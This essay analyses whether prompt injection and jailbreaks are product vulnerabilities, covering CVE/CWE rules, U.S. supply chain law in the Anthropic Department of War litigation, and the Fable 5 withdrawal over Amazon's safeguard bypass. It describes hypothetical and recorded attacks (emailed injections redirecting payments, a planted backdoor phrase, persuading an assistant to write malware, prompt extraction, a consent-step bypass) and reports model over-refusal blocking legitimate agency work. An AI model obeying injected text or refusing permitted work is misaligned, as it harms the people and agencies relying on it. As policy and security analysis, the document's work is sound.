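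Joseph Thacker has argued that prompt injection usually isn't a vulnerability. His colleague, the security researcher Daniel Miessler, disagrees in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?* (2025). On the view Miessler answers, prompt injection only delivers an attack, as a hose might deliver poisoned water to a garden. The vulnerability in that analogy is the plants' susceptibility to poison. Miessler replies that security professionals all call SQL injection a vulnerability, although it too consists of hostile text arriving through an ordinary input. Because the machine confuses data with instructions in both cases, he argues, both should be called vulnerabilities.

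Miessler adds that a risk can be unavoidable and still be a vulnerability. The Pope's work requires him to walk through crowds, which exposes him to attack. Calling this a vulnerability encourages people to look for other ways of doing the job, and Miessler hopes the same label will encourage new designs for AI systems. But he accepts that people who report prompt injection to a company for a reward should have to show a specific attack and its effect.

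NVIDIA also compares prompt injection to SQL injection, but for the opposite purpose. In SQL injection, the database runs the hostile query as designed, and NVIDIA blames the application that passed it on. The history of SQL injection supports NVIDIA on this narrower question, because the usual remedy is to repair the application. But programmers could do this with parameterised queries, and Miessler himself points out that ordinary language has no equivalent. His comparison is therefore a good reason to call prompt injection a vulnerability, but it does not show that the vulnerability always lies with the integrator.

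CVE rule 4.2.14 addresses a closely related problem, in which a product is vulnerable because it uses another product's functionality. If that functionality can be used securely, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own identifier. If there is no secure way to use it, all the affected products share one identifier. If the authority assigning identifiers cannot tell, it should give each product its own.

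In case C, the integrator could have made the assistant secure by requiring a telephone call before any payment to a new account, so the flaw belongs to the assistant. An assistant that has to browse the web and act freely on what it finds is a harder case, because a limit strict enough to make it safe might also make it useless. If nobody knew a secure way to build such a product, the rule would call for one shared identifier, in effect one for the model. While authorities remain unsure, the default is to treat the flaw as belonging to each application, as NVIDIA recommends.

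### The entry for prompt injection

A related catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), sorts flaws by type. Its entry CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, describes a product that builds prompts from outside data in a way that the model fails to distinguish a user's input from the developer's directives. This wording places the mistake in how the prompt is built, which is normally the integrator's work. But the entry also lists training as a stage where the weakness can arise if malicious inputs are not accounted for, and an integrator that rents a finished model cannot repair its training.

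Neither case C nor case D fits the entry exactly. According to its guidance, a different entry might be needed for jailbreaking, or for prompts built from third-party material that the product should not have trusted. Case C involves such material. Even so, 29 CVE records now cite this entry. They include a November 2026 record for OpsTree REMS, a monitoring product whose chat assistant would reveal its hidden instructions to any logged-in user who asked in the right way. A record reproduced by GCVE concerns a set of Amazon tools for building agents. A crafted prompt could bypass the human consent step and then run code on the host computer. Amazon fixed this in version 0.8.5. In both records, as in GitLab's, the affected product is software around a model.

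### Can a model be safe by itself?

The dispute over identifiers reflects a broader argument about where safety can be achieved. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They argue that whether an output is harmful depends on its context. For example, a business can use a program that encrypts every file on a computer to secure its backups, but a criminal can use the same program to hold the business's files for ransom. A malicious user controls much of the context the model receives and can leave out whatever would reveal the purpose, so the model cannot reliably make the right decision. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that developers cannot delegate questions of misuse to the model, and that work on the model alone is unlikely to prevent it.

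The premise about context holds for most cybersecurity requests, but some requests, such as those for detailed help with spreading a pathogen, have few innocent explanations. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 give good support to the premise about hidden purposes. In those tests, the model never refused requests for exploit work that had no malicious framing, so a user who could ask neutrally did not need a jailbreak.

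The argument explains jailbreaks less well. A model that refuses a plain request for ransomware already has enough information to refuse. If it then complies because the user flattered it or invoked an expert, missing context is not the main problem. Meincke and colleagues' persuasive prompts raised compliance even though the substances they asked for were no safer. Case C falls in between. The assistant had information showing that the message came from outside, and a better model might have given it less authority, but only a check outside the email could have established whether the supervisor had approved the payment.

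In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) accepts several of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but objects to their blanket conclusion. Some measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system, and the choice has to be judged case by case. Another objection is that an integrator renting a hosted model can filter its inputs and restrict its powers, but only the developer can change how it responds. UK AISI's comparisons suggest that developers' effort matters a good deal. If the law treated persuadability purely as an application issue, the developers who can reduce it would have less reason to do so. This objection is weaker for models with downloadable weights, which an integrator can retrain.

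Case D shows why the integrator's position matters too. The developer cannot forbid its model to write programs, because many of its customers are programmers. The integrator knows that a housing benefit assistant never needs to write one, and could block all program code without inconveniencing claimants. Narayanan and Kapoor have this kind of contextual knowledge in mind, and here it means that nobody has to make an uncertain judgment about malice. A general chatbot has no narrow purpose, so its operator would have to rely much more on the model's own refusals.

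### The CVE Program's unfinished guidance

By October 2025, a CVE Program working group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. It is meant to clarify when flaws such as prompt injection should receive CVE identifiers. According to the CVE Board's minutes (2025), the group emphasised that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models. Board members wanted precise guidance on how to tell vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits, and had not decided in what format to publish the result.

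The program does not appear to have published the playbook since. In 2026 it focused mostly on a different problem, the large number of ordinary software bugs that AI systems are finding. More than 700 people registered for a forum on that subject in July (CVE Program, 2026), and the program has designed a pilot under which leading AI companies would assign identifiers to bugs their models discover. The August 2026 rules on deciding what is a vulnerability and assigning identifiers mention AI only to forbid basing a decision solely on the type of technology.

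Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* argues for connecting the traditional vulnerability catalogues with newer efforts to record AI risks. The company, which sells security products, observes that attacks such as poisoning and evasion exploit the way models process information and fall outside those catalogues. For now, a product's vendor normally decides first whether a reported flaw deserves an identifier. If the vendor refuses, MITRE, the non-profit that serves as the program's secretariat, can assign one itself after a valid dispute. A researcher with a jailbreak that a developer's policy excludes could therefore still ask for a second decision.

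## Backdoors and supply chain risk in procurement law

Customers who learn of a flaw through a CVE identifier decide for themselves what to do. U.S. federal agencies also have the much stronger power to exclude a supplier whose product is a "supply chain risk". Congress created this power with backdoors in mind, so it suits case A, in which an insider at the developer plants a phrase that makes the benefits assistant pay. In 2026 the government used it against Anthropic in a dispute over limits on the company's model, Claude. That dispute was about refusals and the supplier's control over its product, not persuadability. But the appeals court that sided with the government read the statute so broadly that it might also cover someone who talks a model into a harmful act.

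### What Congress feared

Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019 bars federal agencies from buying certain telecommunications and video surveillance equipment from five Chinese companies (Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua), and from contracting with businesses that depend on it. The ban is based on who made the equipment, whether or not anything is wrong with it, so it does not help decide whether a persuadable model is defective.

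Two other statutes describe a kind of risk instead of naming companies. The older one, section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, lets the Secretary of Defense keep a supplier out of national security systems, such as those for intelligence, military command and weapons. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts its history. In 2010 Congress was concerned that the globalisation of the computer industry had left military systems open to attack, and a Senate report warned that suppliers could introduce counterfeit or malicious code "and other defects". Two years later, the military's instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or other hostile elements.

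Congress extended the idea in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under section 4713 of title 41, the head of an agency can exclude a supplier of information technology from the agency's contracts and subcontracts. If the benefits agency were federal, it could use section 4713 but not section 3252. Croxton (2026) reports in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the government more often gives the supply chain label to companies it suspects of ties to adversarial governments.

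Under both statutes, the official must find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. A supplier can lose substantial revenue. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that the measures against it would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers by 50 to 100 percent.

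### The wording of the two definitions

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, hears all challenges to exclusions under section 4713. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the court quotes that section's definition of supply chain risk, while the California order quotes the one in section 3252.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
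| What they may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | The same first two acts, then "extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Part of the product's life | Design, integrity, manufacturing, production, distribution, installation, operation, maintenance | The same, plus disposition and retirement |
| Which products | National security systems | Covered information technology |
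| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's function, use or operation | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's function, use or operation, or the information on it |

An "adversary" has to be hostile in some way, but "any person" could be a foreign spy, a dishonest employee, the supplier itself or a member of the public.

The wording on intent is harder to interpret. "Sabotage," "maliciously" and "subvert" all suggest hostile intent. "Manipulate" can mean to deceive or tamper, but a pilot also manipulates an aircraft's controls without meaning any harm. Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs in section 4713, which suggests that the others need not involve malice. However, "otherwise" ties "manipulate" to the verbs before it, and courts often read a general word at the end of a list as covering only things of the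 same kind.

Both definitions extend beyond delivery to a product's operation and maintenance. This matters because persuasion happens while a model is running. A statute limited to design and manufacturing would cover case A but not case C, in which an outsider persuades the assistant by email to redirect a payment.

The final words about effect also matter in case C. An assistant that pays a fraudster still works as well as before, so it is not obvious that anyone has "degraded" it, as section 3252 requires. Section 4713 requires only that someone manipulate the product or the information on it, and a false payment record seems to meet that test.

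### Claude's refusals

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) had a version called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. When the Department demanded a contract allowing any lawful use, Anthropic refused to drop these prohibitions. On 3 March 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth determined that Claude was a supply chain risk under both statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge the decision in two courts.

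The Department gave its reasons in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. The memorandum describes AI models as "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", but Michael was worried about manipulation by Anthropic, which he said could disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. He also raised the possibility of hidden biases or backdoors. A government lawyer, Eric Hamilton, told a hearing that the company might "manipulate the software" so that it did not work as the Department expected, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. Neither man was describing a user or outsider persuading the model. When Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders in February, he did not suggest that its models were unsafe, insecure or open to compromise.

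The government's briefs repeatedly cited an episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in which the problem was false refusals, the opposite of persuadability. In 2025 the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. The California court found no sign that the CDC considered the limits malicious or even negligent, or that it was unhappy with the solution. A public health agency is especially likely to get false refusals, because an honest question about a dangerous disease can resemble one from someone planning to spread it.

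### The California ruling

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that section 3252 concerns "covert acts or hacks", whereas Anthropic had stated its position on contract terms openly. A supplier does not, in her view, become an adversary by asking questions or insisting on terms, even if this leads the Department to distrust it. She added that the Department could still choose another AI supplier by ordinary means.

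The technical evidence did not help the government. Once a Claude model was running on the Department's systems, Anthropic could not see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The model could not change by itself, and the Department decided when to install a new one. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce the contractual prohibitions on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but the monitor could not intervene and Anthropic could not see the scores.

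Faced with this evidence, the government stopped arguing that Anthropic might interfere during an operation and argued instead that the company might supply a poisoned update. Judge Lin answered that many defence software suppliers could do that if they wanted to. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings outsiders cannot inspect. This left the government with its distrust of a company that had criticised it in public. Lin found that the government had retaliated against protected speech, and that Hegseth had not properly considered less intrusive measures.

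Her comparison with other models matters for persuadability. If every product on the market shares a risk, the risk alone does not explain why an agency must exclude one supplier. An agency worried about persuasion would need evidence that the supplier's model is easier to persuade than the alternatives.

Lin's reliance on testing is less reassuring, because a backdoor that responds only to a rare phrase, as in case A, could easily survive the tests. A tester who does not know the phrase is unlikely to type it. Still, Lin had little reason to doubt the tests on this record. The Department and its cloud providers test each Claude model before using it, and the government offered no evidence that their tests would miss something Anthropic had planted.

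### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under section 4713 by two votes to one. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, wrote that the Department had "ample support" for finding a risk that the statute covers. He relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude to block tasks it wants to prevent, and noted that these restrictions had stopped government users' tasks more than once. A dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation overseas had also left the Department unsure that the model would perform when needed.

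Lin had given that dispute much less weight. In her account, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but the company did nothing to stop it, and its chief executive told the Department before the exclusion that he had no objection.

The majority's reading of the statute matters more for persuadability than its view of the facts. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, describes that reading in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Anthropic argued that Congress was guarding against hostile states and other bad actors, so a supply chain risk must involve ill intent. The majority disagreed and focused on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant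 or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive or secrecy.

On this view, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks controls how the product operates, and a model that refuses a task denies the agency use of the product. It made no difference that Anthropic had told its customers about its restrictions. The ruling also reflects deference to the Department on national security. The court had already refused in April to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that, in the April decision, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having courts manage the military's supply of AI during a conflict.

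Judge Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that she said at the May hearing that she saw no evidence of "maliciousness" by the company. In her dissent, she read the same words, along with the Act's history, as covering "nefarious actors" who commit intentionally subversive acts by deceptive means. She warned that under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the Department finds unreasonable would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

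Frazier (2026) makes a similar criticism in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, arguing that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its decision when Congress's own words show that it had different threats in mind. This seems right about Congress's purpose, but the text gives the majority some support. Congress had section 3252 available as a model in 2018, yet the newer statute uses "any person" instead of "an adversary" and "manipulate" instead of "subvert". Those changes would be odd if legislators wanted the same limits.

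The different wording also means that both rulings can be correct about their own statutes. Before it won in Washington, the Department had already described the two determinations as distinct actions with different legal authorities, scopes and procedures, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The courts' views of the government's motives are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that it had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

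On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still undecided in the second half of November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The majority's reading stands while the request is pending.

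### The planted phrase

Case A fits both definitions almost word for word. The insider maliciously introduces an unwanted function while the developer is producing the model, and the function later corrupts the agency's payments. Section 3252 would not protect a benefits agency, which does not run a national security system, and a thief who wants housing money may not be an "adversary". Neither problem would arise if a foreign intelligence service planted the phrase in a model that the military used to plan ammunition deliveries.

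Exclusion is also a sensible remedy for a backdoor. The hidden function is in one developer's model, so the agency can remove the danger by removing that model. Instructing staff would not work as well when nobody knows the phrase that triggers the function.

Even so, an agency needs some reason to suspect a particular model. Both statutes concern a risk that someone "may" act, a standard that almost anyone could meet. Planting a backdoor can take so few documents that an outsider who can get text into a developer's training data may not need help from inside the company. Lin rejected the section 3252 designation because the government had no "articulable basis" for suspecting that Anthropic would commit sabotage. Without some such requirement, an agency could exclude any developer by citing a hypothetical saboteur.

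### The stranger's email

The fraudster in case C is a person who skilfully controls the operation of the assistant, causing a payment to the wrong account and a false entry in the agency's records. On the D.C. Circuit's definition of "manipulate", that appears to satisfy section 4713. The quoted text does not require the person to work for the supplier or to act before the agency receives the product. Congress also added "extract data" to the list of acts, which would cover a planted email that got the assistant to send out claimants' files.

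A practical argument also supports this reading. The agency loses the same amount of money in case C as in case A, and it would be strange if an official could exclude a model that obeys one secret phrase but had to keep a model that obeys almost any plausible one.

The best argument against applying the definition to a stranger who writes to the agency is that Congress was defining "supply chain risk", and a supply chain consists of the people who make, ship, install and maintain a product. The definition's broad words have natural explanations that don't include the stranger. "Any person" covers a thief who tampers with a crate's contents in transit, although he works for neither buyer nor seller. "Operation" covers a supplier that runs its product as an online service and can interfere with it at any time. In the Anthropic case, the person who might manipulate the product was its supplier,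 so the court did not have to decide whether the definition could cover a member of the public.

The literal reading would also cover much more than AI. In case B, an attacker gets into the payment records through an ordinary bug in the code that handles attachments, so he too manipulates the operation of the product and the information on it. If that is enough, every program with an exploitable bug is a supply chain risk, and that includes practically every program the government owns. Agencies already deal with such bugs by installing updates, and Congress probably did not mean to let them ban the supplier instead.

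Requiring bad intent would not solve this problem. If the full D.C. Circuit reheard the case and adopted Henderson's view, the ruling would help Anthropic, which acted openly and for reasons it had explained, but not the fraudster, who is a nefarious actor using deception to subvert a government system. Case C therefore depends on whether the manipulator must reach the product through its supply chain, a question the litigation has not raised.

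The same is true of section 3252 in a military setting. If a foreign intelligence service planted text in documents that a military AI assistant reads, and the assistant sent back secret files, an adversary would have covertly subverted the operation of a national security system to surveil it. Lin's phrase "covert acts or hacks" describes this well. The Pentagon's procurement rules also refer to an item that is bought for a sensitive system and whose "loss of integrity" could create a supply chain risk. A general could reasonably argue that an easily hijacked model is such an item. A supplier could reply that the attack came through the documents and that its product arrived as promised.

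An agency that won this argument would still have to show that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. In case C, a telephone call before paying any new account would be enough. A military assistant that has to read hostile documents and act on them within minutes may have no such easy check, so the grounds for excluding a weak model would be stronger.

### The caseworker's malware

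Case D is a worse fit. The caseworker persuades the assistant to write malware and wrecks a stranger's computer. He has "manipulated" the assistant in the majority's sense of operating it skilfully, but so has every colleague who types a clear request and gets a good summary of a letter. If the dictionary definition were the only test, ordinary use would be a supply chain risk.

The statute needs a further limit, and an obvious one is that the manipulation must go against what the agency wants from the product. This would exclude the colleague with the letter but still cover the caseworker and the fraudster. It would also explain the Anthropic decision, since the Department objected to restrictions that interfered with its purposes. But the dictionary definition does not include this limit. A court that adopted it would concede that the reason for controlling a product matters, at least to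 the extent of asking whose purposes the control serves.

This limit would treat some jailbreaks very differently from others. Suppose Claude refuses an army analyst's lawful request, and the analyst rewords it until Claude complies. The developer meant the model to refuse, so this is persuadability in the ordinary sense. On the majority's reasoning, however, the refusal denied the Department the use of its product, and the jailbreak restored that use.

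The caseworker's conduct also has little effect on the agency's own technology. Section 4713 requires an effect on the covered product or the information on it, and the agency did not buy the stranger's computer. Treating the writing of malware as manipulation of the assistant's function would make the act and its effect the same thing, so the second half of the definition would add nothing. An agency worried about caseworkers like this one would do better to discipline them and stop the assistant from writing code.

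### Would it cover every model?

If someone who persuades a model counts as a person who may manipulate a product, then almost all general-purpose models are supply chain risks, because researchers have persuaded almost every model they have attacked. An agency that applied the definition consistently could buy almost none of them.

A defender of the broad reading can answer that meeting the definition does not automatically lead to exclusion. The official must also find exclusion necessary to reduce the risk, not to eliminate it, and replacing a weak model with a stronger one would reduce it. CAISI and Dziemian and colleagues measured wide gaps between models, which would give an agency the product-specific evidence that was missing in California.

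This answer works only if agencies make such comparisons. If every supplier meets the definition, an official who dislikes one company can exclude it for a weakness that all its competitors share. Lin concluded that much the same thing had happened to Anthropic, where the stated risk was common to every black box model and the real reason was the company's criticism of the government. The requirement to consider less intrusive measures offers some protection, but an official can simply assert that there are none, as Hegseth did, and the supplier then has to go to court to show that the official never looked for any.

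An exclusion power is also less necessary when a buyer can measure the weakness. A backdoor is hidden, so an agency may have to act on suspicion, but it can test for persuadability before it signs a contract. It can set a minimum level of resistance to persuasion, compare the bids and choose the best one, without declaring the losing bidders a threat to national security. Ordinary procurement is less useful when the weak model is inside a subcontractor's product, because the agency may not know about it. The government made a version of this argument in California, but Lin pointed out that the Department had not relied on it at the time and that existing rules already deal with risky subcontractors.

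Under the D.C. Circuit's decision, an agency can treat a model's refusals as a supply chain risk because they deny the agency use of the product. Under the broad reading, persuadability would count as a risk too, so the agency could also exclude a model for refusing too little. Anything a developer did to reduce its exposure on one ground would then increase it on the other, unless the developer built a better classifier or gave vetted agencies a less restricted model.

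## A model withdrawn over a bypass: the Fable 5 case of June 2026

Three months after the Department of War excluded Anthropic, partly because Claude refused too much, the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw Claude Fable 5 because it had refused too little. The withdrawal came three days after the model's release and followed a report from Amazon of a way to bypass its safeguards. No court or procurement officer found the model defective, but the episode raised the question of whether every bypass is a fault in the product, or only one that gives an attacker something dangerous. Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating the severity of bypasses.

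### From release to restoration

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 went to the public with the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns about Fable 5 with senior officials. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to get information about cyberattacks that the model was supposed to withhold. It is unclear whether the White House had asked Amazon to run the tests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with officials that the bypass was narrow.

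The Commerce Department's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff, from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Over the next two weeks it trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

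The legal basis was export control, which governs who may receive a technology. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known American use of these powers against a particular frontier model. Officials did not have to show that the product was defective, fell short of what a buyer was promised or had injured anyone. The directive also left Americans free to use Fable 5, though a defect would have affected them equally. It covered Mythos 5 as well, which had fewer safeguards to bypass. This suggests that the government was worried about the underlying model's abilities as well as the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards.

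### Three accounts of the finding

The government has not published its reasoning, and Anthropic says the directive gave no details of the national security concern. The fullest official account comes from David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI. Nolan reports that Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both the administration and Anthropic had found a jailbreak, and that Amodei refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the technique, but it could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

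Anthropic does not dispute that Amazon got past a safeguard. It says the prompts led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same work to other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work and none of the abilities that made Mythos 5 unusual.

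Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security, helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she goes further and denies that there was a bypass. She had read Amazon's paper and says it shows the ordinary work of defenders, who find flaws, fix them and test the fixes. She argues that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. She also recalls that in 2013 an international agreement on export controls covered "intrusion software" so broadly that it inadvertently restricted defenders too.

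Moussouris's expertise gives her view weight, although Anthropic chose to show her the paper and she had signed an open letter against the controls. She agrees with Anthropic on the main technical point, that the results were unremarkable. But she also says the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws. Weaker models also succeeded on that code, so these particular results gave attackers little, but they do not show what the same technique would have produced on code with harder, undiscovered flaws, where Fable 5's greater ability would matter.

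The exploit demonstration is also awkward for Anthropic. The company called the finding a borderline case, in which the safeguards had blocked something unlikely to be dangerous. Yet its later account of its classifiers lists exploit development as a "high-risk" use that the company expects Fable 5 to block. Moussouris would answer that code for testing a repair is defensive, even if it attempts the attack. The same code can serve either purpose, so both descriptions may be accurate.

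### Is every bypass a defect?

On a strict view, a safeguard is defective whenever someone gets past it, even if no harm results. This view is easy to apply because an evaluator needs to know only what the developer meant to block and whether the model did it anyway. It also fits the ordinary meaning of persuadability, which does not depend on how much harm follows.

The safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose, is a problem for the strict view. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Suppose two developers sell equally capable models. One blocks only requests to write exploits, and the other also blocks requests to find simple bugs. If the same prompt gets a list of simple bugs from both models, only the second developer has suffered a bypass, because the first never meant to refuse. Under the strict view,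 then, only the more cautious product is defective, and its maker could cure the defect by blocking less.

The alternative is to count a bypass as a defect only if it unlocks something dangerous. Anthropic's classification of jailbreaks suggests this approach. It ranks minor jailbreaks, which get into the safety margin but no further, below the narrow and universal ones that unlock harmful behaviour. It classes every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor.

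This approach removes the penalty for caution, but someone has to judge how far a technique could go, and one demonstration may be poor evidence of that. A minor bypass can be an early sign of a serious one, so it is reasonable for a developer to investigate every bypass, but that does not mean a buyer should be able to reject the product over each of them.

### The repair and its cost

Anthropic reports that its new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases. In the rest, it says, the model may give information too general to help an attacker. The figure covers one technique, so it does not measure Fable 5's resistance to jailbreaks in general. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that CAISI independently verified the figure. Anthropic says only that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily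 strong.

The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for this increase, so nobody outside the company can work out how many legitimate requests it blocks for each malicious one it stops. Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. The first prediction looks too strong, at least for this technique, but the second was right.

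The safeguards continue to obstruct legitimate work. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledged that the safeguards on its generally available models still block most cybersecurity work, and that the company was still trying to reduce false alarms in secure coding. Anthropic offered vetted security professionals three levels of access with less restrictive classifiers. This helps the defenders who qualify, but a programmer who only wants to debug a website is still subject to the stricter classifiers.

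The repair's security benefit is less clear. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities. If that finding is correct, a user whose request is blocked may get much the same help from the older model. The repair makes more sense as a precaution in case the technique would have revealed more on harder code.

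### Would a zero-bypass standard halt every release?

On the day of the directive, Anthropic objected that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* argued that applying this standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers. The argument assumes that every frontier model has some bypass, that the government considers any bypass enough to withdraw a model, and that it would apply the same rule to every developer.

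The evidence for the first assumption is strong. Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak, but Amazon found a narrow bypass within days. Davies reports that UK AISI has broken every frontier system it has tested. Resilient Cyber describes a June 2026 proof by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt.

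The government probably never applied a zero-bypass standard. On Sacks's account, the administration acted because Anthropic would not fix a known jailbreak, which means it wanted a repair rather than perfection. The two sides disagree about how much chance Anthropic had to comply. Officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking for cooperation, while a source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat. The terms on which the government lifted the controls are better evidence because they do not depend on anyone's memory of a phone call. The government accepted a classifier that still occasionally misses the reported technique.

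A duty to repair could still come close to a ban if developers had to withdraw a model during every repair. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. At that pace, about 20 reports a year, handled one after another, would keep a model off the market almost permanently. A workable rule would have to let developers keep selling a product while they fixed less serious problems, as vendors of ordinary software do.

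The third assumption conflicts with what an administration official told Axios. According to Nolan, the official said that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because they did not exceed Mythos's level of capability, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release. A rule limited to such models would not have stopped weaker ones in June. But frontier developers compete to build more capable models, so it would soon have applied to most of their important releases. In practice, releases continued, and by October Anthropic itself had made Fable 5.1 generally available.

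The official's reasoning also has a gap. The government was concerned about the model's full abilities, but Amazon had shown only that its technique unlocked results that weaker models could also produce. To justify the directive by citing Mythos's exceptional ability, officials needed some reason to think the technique could unlock that ability. They may have had one, but they have not made it public.

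Regulators also have options between requiring perfection and accepting any safeguard. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a minimum standard that FAR.AI proposed in July alongside its comparison of four models. The standard consists entirely of defences that some developers already use, so it could not halt every release. Anthropic does not oppose government power over releases in principle. Its statement said that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

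### A scale for jailbreaks

After the controls were lifted, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. CJS is based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. An evaluator scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
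|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level results, or a large saving of time for experts | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | One technique works for many targets or kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works within a try or two and needs little skill with AI models | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

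The evaluator adds the scores to get one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores.

Evaluators can raise the calculated level at their discretion, for example if a narrow technique has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no repair is likely soon, but they cannot lower it. This prevents a developer from calculating a high score and then explaining it away. The calculation itself still requires judgement, so a developer that wanted a low result could argue at the start that the capability gain is zero.

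Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model into finding it that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. If someone jailbreaks a model into finding it today, the gain is zero, because every scanner detects it. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the score falls because other tools have improved.

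The bypass Amazon found, which led to the withdrawal, would probably also have scored CJS-0, the lowest level on the scale. This assumes Anthropic is right that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration and that several could find the same vulnerabilities.

### A defect that depends on competitors

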